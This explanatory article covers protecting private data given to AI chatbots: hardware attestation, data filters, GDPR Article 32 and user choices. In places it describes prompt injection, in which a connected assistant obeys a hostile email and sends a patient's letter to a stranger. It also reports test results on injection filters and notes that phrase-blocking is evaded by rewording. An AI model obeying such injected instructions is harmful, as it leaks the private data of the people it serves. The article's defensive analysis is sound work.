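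Ordinary encryption ends when the service decrypts a chat to run the model. Confidential computing closes part of this gap by protecting data during processing, inside a sealed part of the hardware called a trusted execution environment, as Lugani and Narjala (2026) explain in *Verifiable, private AI*. Before a phone sends anything, it checks what it is connecting to, a process called remote attestation:

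1. The phone asks the server to prove which software it is running.
2. The server's hardware signs a digital fingerprint of that software.
3. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only the sealed environment can read it.

Google's *Private AI Compute* works on this principle and runs Gemini models on the company's own chips. Google says in a technical brief that administrators cannot access the programs that process users' data. Apple and Meta have similar systems, called Private Cloud Compute and Private Processing respectively. Apple extended its system to Google's data centres in June 2026, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

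NCC Group (2025), a security company, assessed Google's system and reported a number of flaws, which Google said it had fixed or was fixing. NCC Group also noted that the system relies on Google's proprietary hardware. Its main reservation, quoted in The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), was that Google has limited the exposure of user data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". The design therefore protects users much better against a dishonest employee than against Google itself, or presumably a government that can compel Google.

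Sealed hardware can also fail. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to read data from the sealed areas of Intel processors, and the keys those processors used for attestation. Even when the hardware works, it protects data only during processing. A connected assistant on a sealed server could still follow instructions in a hostile email and send the patient's letter to a stranger.

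### What filters add

A filter can catch private data that has a recognisable form. Payment card numbers are the easiest case, because the last digit is calculated from the others. The filter doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. If the total isn't divisible by 10, the number isn't a valid card number. A random 16-digit number passes one time in ten, so the filter will still flag some order numbers by mistake. Similar rules can find many passwords and access keys for online services.

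These filters are most useful before the text reaches the chatbot. If an employer's software removes card numbers from prompts, the numbers never enter the provider's logs or training data. Developers can also filter training data, and Google removed some personal information from VaultGemma's training data before training the model.

A filter that matches patterns will miss "Her appointment is at three" and most of a medical letter. It may also miss a card number written in words or split between two messages. Filters that use a language model can recognise names and illnesses, but they still need a way to determine who is entitled to the information.

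Filters against prompt injection also help, but they make the assistant fail at more ordinary tasks. In Hempel and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1, one such filter reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 9.5%, but the assistant completed only 40.1% of ordinary tasks. The filter reduced task completion about as much as CaMeL did and let far more attacks through. David C is especially doubtful of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

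### The legal duty

In the European Union, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to protect personal data with security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account their cost and what current technology allows. It mentions encryption, replacing names with codes, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing. The duty applies both to the organisation that decides how to use the data, such as a clinic, and to a company that processes it on the clinic's behalf, such as a chatbot provider. A breach of Article 32 can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

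Article 32 requires appropriate security, which needn't be perfect. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove it was appropriate. A clinic whose assistant leaked letters after reading a hostile email would probably have to explain why it had combined private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, despite warnings from security agencies and developers about that combination. Evidence that the assistant refused to write harmful text would help little, because Article 32 covers risks such as loss and unauthorised access.

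### What users can change

Users can't inspect a provider's servers, but a few choices make a real difference to their own exposure:

- **What they paste.** A patient can usually ask about a letter after removing her name, address and patient number. This doesn't make the chat anonymous, but a leaked copy is then harder to connect to her.
- **What they connect.** An assistant can't leak a mailbox it has no access to. Someone who needs a connection for one task can remove it afterwards, and should avoid combining private files with web browsing and the ability to send messages.
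- **What the provider keeps.** Opting out of training keeps new chats out of future models, and deleting old chats limits what a thief can find. Users usually have to do each separately.
- **What the assistant may do alone.** Requiring approval before it sends anything helps if the user checks the recipient and the content each time. ChatGPT users with sensitive accounts connected can also turn on Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes as optional and available to eligible personal accounts.
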